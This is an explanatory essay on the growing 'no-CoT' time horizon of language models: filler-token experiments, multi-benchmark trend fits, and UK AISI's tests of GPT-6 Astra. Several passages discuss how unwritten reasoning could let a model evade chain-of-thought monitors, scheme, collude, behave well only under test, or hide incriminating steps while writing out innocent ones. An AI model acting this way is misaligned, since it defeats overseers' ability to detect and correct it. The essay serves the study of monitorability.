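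Filler helped more on questions that require chaining facts together. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions and from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. On two-hop questions, filler multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.2 for Opus 4, compared with 1.3 for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems.

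This is odd, because following a chain of facts is a serial task and filler adds no serial steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found an even larger effect on another serial task. A typical question states that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to compute 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. Filler raised the accuracy of the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 on such questions from 31% to 61%.

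The team converted the model's internal states into predicted tokens and found the intermediate values at the filler positions. The values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered without filler, so the network seemed to spread the same sequence of steps over more positions. It is less clear why this makes the answer more accurate. Sachan had speculated that a network might repeat a noisy calculation in several places and average out the errors.

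### How much text, and what kind

Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen tokens. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 49.0% when the filler counted to 30, 51.0% at 300 and 51.5% at 1,000, then fell to 50.2% at 3,000. Opus 4 did best at 300 and had lost nearly half of its gain by 3,000. The gain from repeating the problem also levels off quickly. Opus 4.5 scored 49.2% with two copies and 51.3% with three, and ten copies added almost nothing more.

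The content of the filler made little difference to Opus 4.5 on these problems. It scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a mock Latin placeholder text. Filler content mattered more for some other models. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower with scrambled sequences than with orderly ones when it had to recall a number and add to it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3 235B. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its multiplication score when the prompt contained no worked examples, but raised it when there were ten.

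Whether a model gains at all also depends on the task. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests of 13 models on nested arithmetic, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 gained nothing from counting to 100. Brauer and colleagues found that the same model improved from 31% to 46% on the equations. A null result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use filler.

### Extra computation or a different reading of the prompt

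A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested a simpler explanation. Models are sensitive to prompt details, and the extra text might just signal that a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt even told the model in the prompt that the filler was there to give it extra space to process the problem.

Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by changing the wording:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
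| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, described as distractor tokens | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no description | 50.4% |
| Filler promised but left out | 45.8% |

The description clearly isn't what helps, but the filler itself could still change how the model treats the question, and something like this sometimes happens. Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals or colours reduced another Qwen model's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model stopped giving short answers. When they blocked the filler positions in Qwen3 235B from using any earlier text, the gain on multiplication without worked examples remained, so it can't have come from work on the question at those positions.

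Repeating the question may also partly substitute for worked examples. When Opus 4.5 had to add two recalled numbers with no examples in the prompt, repeats raised its score from 64.7% to 84.7%, about what it got with both ten examples and repeats. Greenblatt doesn't know why. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice exams for small open models, with smaller gains for larger models. Greenblatt found the opposite pattern, and the gains in this paper might come from a similar effect.

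Brauer and colleagues have the best evidence that models use filler tokens for extra computation. They paired questions that add the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and another person's age at death plus 93. While DeepSeek V3 worked on one question, they replaced its stored internal states at only the filler positions with those from the other question. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. If the filler were just a general signal to try harder, its internal states would not carry the answer to a particular question. The team also found no gain from filler placed before the question, where such a signal should work just as well.

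These experiments show that the model uses computation done at the filler positions, but not that this computation accounts for the whole gain. Sachan had warned that a model might simply move its usual calculation to those positions. But for capable models with worked examples in the prompt, extra computation explains the results better than a change in how the model reads the prompt. Outside researchers can't run the same experiment on Opus 4.5 or Gemini because it requires access to the model's internal states.

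### What filler does to the trend

Allowing extra text makes progress look faster if newer models gain from it and older ones don't. On the competition problems, the horizon doubled about every 13 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 when each problem was stated once, and about every 11 months when it was stated five times, because GPT-4 gained nothing from the repeats. When the comparison starts from Opus 3, which gained a little, the two doubling times differ by only about two weeks. These estimates use a rough conversion in which each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 1.8.

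Gemini 3 Pro's odds of answering a two-hop question correctly were fourteen times GPT-4's when Gemini was given filler, and about eight times GPT-4's without it. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the extra text.

If Greenblatt is right that the gain stays at about 0.4 doublings once a model can use repeats, it steepens the trend only when models first become able to use them. It doesn't affect comparisons between two models that both benefit, and its effect over a long period is small. Ward and colleagues estimate that the no-CoT horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, or about seven times in total. An extra 0.4 doublings at the end would shorten the doubling time by about 20 days.

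The scores with filler are probably more relevant to safety. Greenblatt argues that a model in real use will usually have plenty of other tokens to use for unwritten reasoning. Kimi K2.5 could also write its own filler, and its score on the equations rose from 29% to 46% when it counted to 25 before answering. In *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift*, Opus 4.5 could handle arithmetic problems about one step longer after 240 lines of irrelevant output, though there was no strong evidence of a similar benefit in other models.

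Filler may help newer models more. In Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic test, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57%, close to Greenblatt's result on similar problems, and raised the newer Opus 4.6's from 62% to 92%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.6 for Opus 4.5 and about 7 for Opus 4.6. Baherwani and colleagues couldn't prefill Opus 4.6's replies and warn that this may have skewed the sample, so the test needs repeating. If the larger gain is real, scores with filler will keep rising faster than scores without it.

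## Forty-three benchmarks from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5

Greenblatt's nine-month doubling time comes from one subject and covers little more than two doublings. In mid-2026, Ward and 20 colleagues, including Greenblatt, published a much broader measurement. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. They found that GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes without CoT, and that the no-CoT horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019.

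### The tests and GPT-5.5's scores

The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, puzzles, software tool use, and safety-related topics such as steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text) and reasoning about how to scheme. The headline figures come from short-answer benchmarks, 32 of them for GPT-5.5. The team used the benchmarks with longer answers or several turns to check those figures. In a task with several turns, a model issues a command, reads the output and issues another, so it gets new text to work from between steps even if it writes no reasoning.

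For GPT-5.5, the testers set the reasoning effort to "none" and asked each question eight times. The team's follow-up in September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, lists scores for both models on 37 of the benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculations | 100% | 100% |
| GSM1K | Grade-school word problems | 84% | 97% |
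| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| N-hop lookup | Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Test-case prediction | Predicting the results of code tests | 54% | 98% |
| Competition mathematics | Contest problems | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | Finding the best move | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Working out the rule behind a grid pattern | 28% | 92% |
| Sudoku | Number grids | 25% | 31% |
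| KenKen | Number grids with arithmetic clues | 3% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 scored 84% on GSM1K, a set of new problems written to resemble GSM8K. Comparing this with the 17.9% that the largest PaLM scored on GSM8K in 2022 gives some idea of how much the baseline has risen.

The competition problems appear to be Greenblatt's collection with a few removed. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of that collection when each problem appeared once, so GPT-5.5 seems to have done worse in mathematics than this older model, although the prompts differed. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.2, which solved 27%.

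The follow-up also fitted separate horizons for individual benchmarks. Astra's ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in a record of another AI's actions. An overall horizon of a few minutes averages over these very different abilities.

### Difficulty in minutes and in tokens

Ward and colleagues define human solve time as the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil, but no help from a language model. A person with a calculator can multiply two six-digit numbers in seconds, so the question counts as very short, even though a model has to do the whole multiplication in its layers. If people were timed without a calculator, the same model would get a longer horizon.

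Claude Opus 4.7 estimated only some of these times, an improvement on the competition-mathematics study, where a model estimated all of them. But if Opus 4.7's errors grow with difficulty, they would distort the doubling time here too.

The reasoning-token horizon measures a question's difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human time. The reference model, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 called o3-mini, attempted each question eight times with its reasoning on. A question's difficulty is the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. If three attempts succeed with 900, 1,400 and 2,100 tokens, and the other five fail, one of them after only 600, the question counts as a 900-token question. Using the minimum excludes most of the rambling and double-checking that reasoning models do.

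Using the minimum can also bias the results. An easy question may have eight successes to choose from, while a hard question may have only one, so the hard question's count is more likely to include unnecessary text. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question can make the count far too low.

The team dropped from this scale any question that o3-mini never solved. They report that models without CoT rarely solved such questions. Leaving out these mostly wrong answers probably makes the token horizon a little too long.

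GPT-5.5's token horizon is about 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 English words. Without writing out its reasoning, it correctly answers about half of the questions for which o3-mini has to write at least that much. It may reach those answers by a much shorter route, so the horizon doesn't mean that it silently goes through the same 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

### How the team calculated its intervals

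Any choice of benchmarks is partly arbitrary, so the team checked how much the results depended on it. They used bootstrapping, a standard statistical method that repeats the whole calculation on randomly resampled versions of the data.

In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew 32 times at random from the 32 benchmarks, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appeared several times and others not at all. Any one benchmark is missing from about 36% of repetitions. They then redrew the questions within each benchmark, and the model's attempts at each question, in the same way. They also shifted the human times at random, using a model of how noisy those times are. Each repetition gives new horizons and a new doubling time, and the 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

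Redrawing whole benchmarks makes the intervals reflect how results might differ on other kinds of task. Redrawing only questions would have missed that variation and made the large benchmarks look very precise. Benchmark sizes differ widely: one on causal reasoning has 5,250 questions, and another on physical intuition has 48. The team also gave every benchmark equal weight, so that the large ones would not dominate, and corrected scores for guessing. The usual correction counts a score at the guessing rate as zero, so on questions with four options, 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%.

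GPT-5.5's estimated horizon is 3.0 minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so the top of the interval is about 21 times the estimate. For Opus 4.5 on software tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the top was 4.4 times the estimate with the old set of tasks and 2.3 times with a larger set. More tasks, especially long ones, would probably narrow GPT-5.5's interval too.

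Bootstrapping only resamples the benchmarks that the team chose, so it can't show how models would have done on kinds of tasks that none of those benchmarks include.

### The doubling times

| Scale | Doubling time | 95% interval | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 373 days | 167–691 days | about 3 minutes |
| Reasoning tokens | 437 days | 341–571 days | about 1,500 tokens |

The two results agree, since each doubling time lies within the other's interval. This is good evidence that errors in the human times did not create the trend, because o3-mini's token counts don't depend on them. It is weaker evidence against other problems, because both scales use the same models' answers to the same benchmarks. A poor choice of benchmarks or a prompt that held older models back would affect both.

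The token interval is much narrower, partly because the team included uncertainty in the human times but not in the token counts. The difference in width is therefore weak evidence about which scale is better.

The interval of 167 to 691 days means that the horizon could have been doubling anywhere from every five and a half months to every 23 months. In the team's other checks, the central estimate stayed roughly the same when they added the longer tasks, left out any single model, or kept only questions with measured human times. Within individual domains, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days. The overall figure of 373 days can be near the slow end of that range because the fit pools the domains rather than averaging their doubling times. The pooled fit also mixes short tasks that are hard for models with long ones that are easy for them.

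### Checking the projection

Ward and colleagues extended the trend and got a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030. Their data end in April 2026. From the end of that month to 1 January 2028 is 611 days, and to 1 January 2030 it is 1,342 days. A horizon that starts at h₀ minutes and doubles every D days reaches

h = h₀ × 2^(days / D)

Starting from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, a doubling time of 373 days gives 1.64 doublings by 2028 and 3.60 by 2030, or about 9 and 36 minutes. Both are higher than the published figures, probably because the team extended the fitted trend line, which passes below GPT-5.5. A line at 2.1 minutes in April 2026 would reproduce both published figures and put GPT-5.5 about half a doubling, or six months, ahead of the trend.

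| Starting horizon, end of April 2026 | Doubling time | January 2028 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 min | 373 days | 6.5 min | 25 min |
| 3 min | 373 days | 9 min | 36 min |
| 3 min | 691 days | 5.5 min | 11.5 min |
| 3 min | 167 days | 38 min | 13 hours |

The token projection is easier to reproduce. Starting from 1,500 tokens and doubling every 437 days gives about 4,000 by 2028 and 12,600 by 2030, close to the published figures of 3,700 and 12,000.

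According to the paper, even the slowest growth in its interval leads to almost 10 minutes by 2030, close to the figure in the third row. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for the fastest growth. The central projection deserves little confidence because, as the last row shows, the same interval allows both 11.5 minutes and 13 hours by 2030.

### Why mathematics alone gave nine months

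Nine months is about 274 days, which is well within the interval of 167 to 691 days, so the two studies may not disagree. If the difference is real, the choice of models probably explains much of it. The nine-month figure is for Anthropic's strongest models, and the same data give 11 to 13 months when the trend starts from GPT-4, which is consistent with Ward and colleagues' 373 days.

The doubling time may also depend on the subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. A doubling time of 274 days would fall within Ward and colleagues' range for single domains. Mathematics could be one of the faster-improving domains, because developers train models heavily on it.

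The levels are even harder to compare than the growth rates. Opus 4.5's 3.5 minutes is how long a strong student takes on mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5's 3 minutes is how long an average person with a calculator takes on a mixture of tasks. The two numbers are probably similar by coincidence.

### GPT-6 Astra on the same tests

The projection held for only a few months. GPT-6 Astra, which the team tested in September 2026, scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. It answered every n-hop question correctly, including those with ten hops.

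These scores are too high for the suite to measure Astra's horizon well. The fitted curve for the short-answer benchmarks put it at 2.5 hours, but the interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the length of the longest tasks. The curve was also shallow. Each doubling of task length reduced the odds of success by only about 17%, compared with 40% to 50% for METR's software agents. On such a curve, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks of a given length would double its horizon.

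To get a more plausible estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. That reduced the estimated horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The team guesses 15 to 40 minutes.

One reader of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that nothing in the data justifies the zeros, and would not have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The team replied that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as KenKen and Sudoku, so it would surely fail long versions of them. That is a fair reason to include some zeros, but it doesn't establish how many. The horizon is over an hour with one imaginary zero-score benchmark, and between 13 and 28 minutes with twenty. The reader concluded that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that it would be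 above 8 minutes if it had one, which is closer to what the data support.

Noisy human times could also make Astra's horizon look too long. Noise flattens the curve, and if a model succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this might lower the horizons of the strongest models on software tasks by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to 60%. GPT-5.5 should be less affected, because it averaged about 57% on the 37 benchmarks, while Astra averaged about 77%.

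Even 8 minutes would be well ahead of the trend, which was projected to reach only 7 minutes by January 2028. If the team's guess of 15 to 40 minutes is right, Astra arrived two and a half to four years early. One model can't establish a new growth rate, and Astra may be a different kind of model from those behind the trend, since Subramani describes it as a looped transformer. But the published projection is clearly too low for the best available model.

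### Memorised answers and the lower bound

Ward and colleagues answer the worry that they measured memory by arguing that many of their benchmarks require a lot of reasoning. The results for separate domains support them, because even in the slowest domain the horizon doubled every 387 days. If models had improved mainly by learning more facts, horizons should have grown quickly in domains that depend on knowledge and slowly elsewhere.

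Leaked answers could still affect every domain. Some of the questions, such as those from GPQA and the programming contests on Codeforces, were online before the team collected them. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on these questions, which would make the trend too steep.

The paper calls its figure a lower bound because models may underperform when forced to answer at once, or hide reasoning in their output. Astra's results with filler tokens show that a test without filler can miss some ability. Counting to 500 after the question raised its score in competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. But on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points.

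Calling the result a "lower bound" accounts for these two problems, but not for errors that would make it too high, such as leaked answers or overestimates of how long humans take. GPT-5.5's true horizon on these tasks could therefore be below three minutes, which the interval also allows.

### What a model could do in three minutes

Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a model to recognise a test, decide whether to comply with an instruction, or choose among several visible options. They think long-term planning probably needs more time, including deciding to collude with other copies of the same model or to "training-game", which means behaving well in training for strategic reasons. They expect that a model with 25 minutes could do much more to subvert oversight. They do not claim that current models are hiding their reasoning.

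Some of the suite's scores are more direct evidence than a conversion into minutes. Without CoT, GPT-5.5 scored 68% on the strategic-scheming questions with numerical answers and 36% on the open-ended ones. Astra scored 92% and 85%. GPT-5.5 did much worse at coming up with a strategy than at giving a number, which fits the paper's distinction between simple decisions and planning, but the gap was only 7 points for Astra.

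One reader of the Astra results argued that four minutes is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that a model could repeat such thoughts any number of times during a long task. Another reader replied that even 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, assuming AI companies are reasonably competent.

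Repetition helps less than the first reader suggests. A model can pass unwritten results only to higher layers, so it can't extend a hidden plan indefinitely without putting something into the text. But it can leave traces in its visible actions, and some harmful behaviour needs no long plan. A model that behaves well whenever it seems to be under test, and badly otherwise, only has to repeat the same short decision, and three minutes may already be enough for that kind of behaviour.

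Ward and colleagues want AI companies to track no-CoT capability, and note that their suite is cheap to run. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI later studied this capability together with models' ability to control what they write in their chains of thought. They concluded in November 2026 that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

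## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tested how well the model does competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning. Astra's 50% time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. Both figures appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

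Ward and colleagues' test suite was too easy to measure Astra well, so AISI's result is probably the clearest single measurement of how much Astra improved on earlier models at reasoning without writing it down. The result covers only mathematics.

### The September and December figures

According to OpenAI's short summary of the test, the problems came from mathematics competitions, and Astra answered them in a single forward pass. A chart plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, with a 95% interval for Astra only. OpenAI did not name the competitions, give the number of problems, or explain where the human solving times came from. It has since revised the card several times, but the change log up to 29 September lists no change to AISI's results.

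*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reported on AISI's tests of new models since May. It found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a student who is strong at competition mathematics about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

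Astra's two horizons differ by a factor of 1.3, or about 0.4 doublings, and 凤凰网 does not explain the difference. Several ordinary changes to the test could cause it. Stating each problem several times in the prompt lengthens a capable model's horizon by about this much, and raising all the human solving times by 30% would have a similar effect. But a 30% rise would lengthen Sol's horizon only from 3.6 minutes to 4.7, so the 6-minute model is probably a different one. In Greenblatt's data, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had horizons of about 3.5 and 3.9 minutes in November 2025, so 6 minutes would be unsurprising for a model from the first half of 2026.

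凤凰网 reports that the human times are estimates, but it is unclear who or what made them. Greenblatt had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the median AIME participant would need. AISI's strong competition student sounds like a similar reference group, so AISI may have used a similar method or even some of the same problems.

If a model estimated the times, the 30.9-minute figure is less reliable than the ratio between Astra and Sol, as with Greenblatt's horizons. But errors that grow with difficulty affect the ratio more here, because the two horizons are further apart. If long problems take less time than estimated (k = 0.75, as in the earlier table), Astra's true horizon is 5 times Sol's instead of 8.6 times. If they take longer (k = 1.5), it is 25 times Sol's.

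### How large the jump is

| Comparison | Ratio | Doublings | Time needed at nine months per doubling | Time needed at 373 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September: Sol at 3.6 min, Astra at 30.9 min | 8.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| December: best earlier model at 6 min, Astra at 40 min | 6.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |

Greenblatt found a doubling time of nine months for competition mathematics, and Ward and colleagues give 373 days for their whole suite. The December comparison is better for judging the trend in the best available models, because Sol was apparently not the best model at reasoning without writing it down before Astra.

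Some progress was expected from the earlier trend alone. Astra probably followed Sol by less than half a year, since Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, the latest model in Ward and colleagues' data, which end in April 2026. In half a year, a horizon that doubles every nine months grows from 3.6 minutes to 5.7. Astra's measured horizon was more than five times as long as that. Astra may still be a one-time jump, after which the old trend resumes.

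An outside team's results support a jump of about this size. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports scores of 77% for Astra and 39% for GPT-5.5 on what appears to be Greenblatt's competition set, so Astra's odds of a correct answer were 5.2 times as high. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds on this set by roughly 1.8, so the increase corresponds to about 2.8 doublings. The conversion is crude and the baseline is GPT-5.5 instead of Sol, but the result doesn't depend on AISI's problems or its estimates of human time.

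The outside team described its overall guess of 15 to 40 minutes as in line with AISI's figure. That guess covers many kinds of task, so the horizon the team fitted for competition mathematics alone is the closer comparison. The direct fit gave 15.2 minutes. The median over bootstrap repetitions was 24.3 minutes, with a 95% interval from 17.1 to 41.2.

The direct fit of 15.2 minutes lies below its own interval, probably because the repetitions add random noise to the human times, which lengthens a strong model's fitted horizon. The team recommends relying on the interval when the two disagree, and both of AISI's figures fall inside it. Still, the direct fit is a reason to suspect that Astra's horizon on these problems is closer to 15 minutes than 30.

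Greenblatt chose problems that would take between one and ten minutes, so even a 15-minute estimate extrapolates beyond that set. AISI's 30.9 minutes would also be an extrapolation unless its set included many harder problems. For comparison, the AIME gives students three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each.

If Astra's odds of solving a problem fall by a factor of 1.8 with each doubling of the problem's length, as the fitted curve implies, a 30.9-minute horizon means that it solves about three-quarters of 8-minute problems and about a quarter of two-hour ones. The 8-minute figure is easy to believe, since Astra scored 77% on Greenblatt's set. Solving a quarter of two-hour problems without writing anything down would be remarkable, and confirming it would require a test on problems of that length.

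Astra can't do half-hour tasks of every kind without writing its reasoning down. The outside team could fit a usable time horizon for 16 individual benchmarks, and the median was only 2 to 3 minutes. That median understates Astra's ability because it leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra scored nearly full marks, but it does suggest that competition mathematics is one of Astra's strengths.

### How much remembered answers could explain

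AISI warned in September that contamination might have inflated Astra's horizon. Remembered answers to long problems would inflate it most, because those problems determine where the curve crosses 50%.

A rough calculation shows how much contamination it would take. Suppose Astra remembers the answers to a share c of the problems, whatever their length, and solves the others at a success rate s. Its total success rate is then c + (1 − c)s. For this to reach one half on problems of 30.9 minutes, the share has to be

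c = (0.5 − s) / (1 − s)

The success rate s depends on Astra's true horizon. The table again assumes that each doubling of problem length divides the odds of success by 1.8.

| Astra's true horizon | Success on 30.9-minute problems without memory | Share of answers it would have to remember |
|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 41% | 15% |
| 10 min | 28% | 31% |
| 6 min | 20% | 38% |
| 3.6 min | 14% | 42% |

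A moderate leak could therefore explain part of the result. If Astra had memorized 15% of the answers, a true horizon of 20 minutes would be measured as 31 minutes. A leak could explain the whole jump only if Astra were no better than Sol at solving these problems and had memorized 42% of the answers, while Sol had memorized almost none. Smaller leaks would be enough if Astra's real curve is flatter than assumed here.

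Contamination on that scale is unlikely, because Astra also improved a lot on tests that have nothing to do with contest mathematics. The outside team's scores include these:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne questions, about what a character in a story believes | 59% | 99% |
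| Logic puzzles | 3% | 35% |

Leaked contest answers probably don't explain these gains. Some of the questions were online, so separate leaks could have affected each test, but it would be quite a coincidence if they had all helped Astra and not GPT-5.5. Astra also did much better than Sol on new chained questions that Subramani wrote, which is further evidence against leaks as the explanation.

This evidence makes it very likely that Astra improved a great deal, but it doesn't show that the 30.9-minute figure is right. To show that, AISI would have to check whether Astra's success falls smoothly as problems get harder, as Greenblatt did for the Opus models, or test Astra on competitions held after its training data ended.

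AISI's figure rose between September and December, so the institute evidently did not conclude in those three months that leaked answers had produced most of the jump. But neither Taylor and colleagues' abstract nor 凤凰网 mentions contamination. Until AISI publishes this kind of contamination check for Astra, readers have no more reason to trust the 40-minute figure than the 30.9-minute one.

### Little time to test, and a setting that outsiders lack

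AISI also cautioned that it had limited time to test Astra, which restricted the depth of its analysis. This caution applies to all its September work on the model, and it is hard to say which way the time limit would have biased the mathematics result. With more time, AISI could have removed leaked or faulty problems, which might have lowered the horizon. It could also have looked for prompts that bring out more of the model's ability, which would have raised it.

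The second effect could be large. Astra gained 12 points in competition mathematics from counting to 500, which is about one and a half doublings by the same rough conversion as before. The capable models that Greenblatt tested in 2025 gained about 0.4 doublings. The conversion is least reliable near the top of the scale, where errors in the answer key begin to matter. Still, if AISI gave Astra no filler, the horizon it measured may be much too short for a model that has other text to work with.

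Outside researchers also can't repeat the test in the most direct way, by turning reasoning off, because OpenAI offers that setting for GPT-5.5 but not for Astra. The outside team used the lowest setting available to it, "low", and told the model to answer from immediate recall, without planning, checking or using scratch space. The team then checked the reasoning-token counts that OpenAI returns, which were zero for all 71,000 replies in the filler experiments alone.

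This workaround lets anyone with access to Astra run a similar test without the missing setting, and the team's results on mathematics roughly agree with AISI's. But as in Subramani's test, the token counts come from OpenAI, and a model that can reason but has been told not to may behave differently from one whose reasoning is turned off. The team also asked Astra each question only once, compared with eight times for GPT-5.5, though it saw almost no variation in Astra's answers.

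### How OpenAI and others read the result

OpenAI said at launch that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. It based this mainly on its own tests, in which Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there.

AISI concluded more narrowly that Astra's much stronger unwritten reasoning and greater control over its written reasoning could help it evade monitoring. When AISI told the models to follow a constraint on what they wrote in their chain of thought, Astra did so in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, though this control weakened considerably over longer reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and in September it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs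 and any other evidence. A longer no-CoT horizon weakens only the evidence that comes from written reasoning.

Some press coverage blurred this difference. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described Astra as better at avoiding monitoring. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that AISI had found the model more opaque than its predecessors. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was closer to the finding. In a post quoted by The Stack, he wrote that Astra had capabilities that "could help it avoid detection" and that it could solve much harder problems without showing its reasoning.

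OpenAI had seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it suggested that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The no-CoT horizon roughly measures where that limit lies. If AISI is right, the limit for mathematics moved from problems that take a strong student under four minutes to problems that take half an hour or more, so OpenAI's suggestion is much less reassuring than it would have been for Sol.

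The limit isn't strict either. As Korbak and colleagues explained in 2025, a model with a harmful aim could write out the innocent parts of a long calculation and do only the incriminating parts in its layers. The whole calculation could then be much longer than the model's no-CoT horizon.

According to TNW, Ryan Greenblatt said that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against a race into unmonitorability. Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, called the loss of monitorability a concerning trend and attributed it to a jump in intelligence rather than a change in the model's design. He added that monitors that read both a model's reasoning and its actions, as OpenAI's do, still worked reliably.

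Greenblatt and Pachocki disagreed in public, but they disagree less about the measurement itself. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have disputed AISI's figure, and the company printed it in its own safety document. In November, Pachocki and colleagues described monitorability as central to OpenAI's safety cases, the structured arguments a developer makes that a system is safe enough to train or use. They noted that monitors can also examine a model's actions or internal states, but that OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of thought as well. OpenAI therefore has good reason to take a longer no-CoT horizon seriously, even if Astra is otherwise better behaved, as the company believes.

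No comparable figures seem to be public for Astra's current competitors. AISI's September chart has no Claude or Gemini models, and 凤凰网's account of the December report gives no horizon for them or for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to that account, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, but unwritten reasoning may not be the cause. It is therefore unclear whether Astra is an exception or only the first model to reach this level.

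draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants all the leading developers to publish their models' no-CoT horizons together with their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI has already done so. If other developers followed, outsiders could check whether a jump like Astra's is what better text prediction normally brings.

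## What makes the baseline rise

The three likely causes of the rise in no-CoT scores are better text prediction, networks that run more layers for each token, and training on long written reasoning. These causes overlap, since a network with more layers usually predicts text better. Outsiders also can't separate their effects cleanly, because the leading developers publish too little about their models.

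### Better text prediction

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't trained on:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A model that gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens.

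Pretraining gives a model practice at no-CoT reasoning because people often write down a result without showing the working. A book might give the sides of a trapezoid and then state that its area is 768. The model has to predict "768" in a single forward pass, either from memory or by computing it. Models learn common phrases early, so further drops in perplexity probably depend more and more on predicting tokens like this one.

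Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought, according to OpenAI's summary of *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, the November study by Pachocki and colleagues. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) had already credited better pretraining with making models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all."

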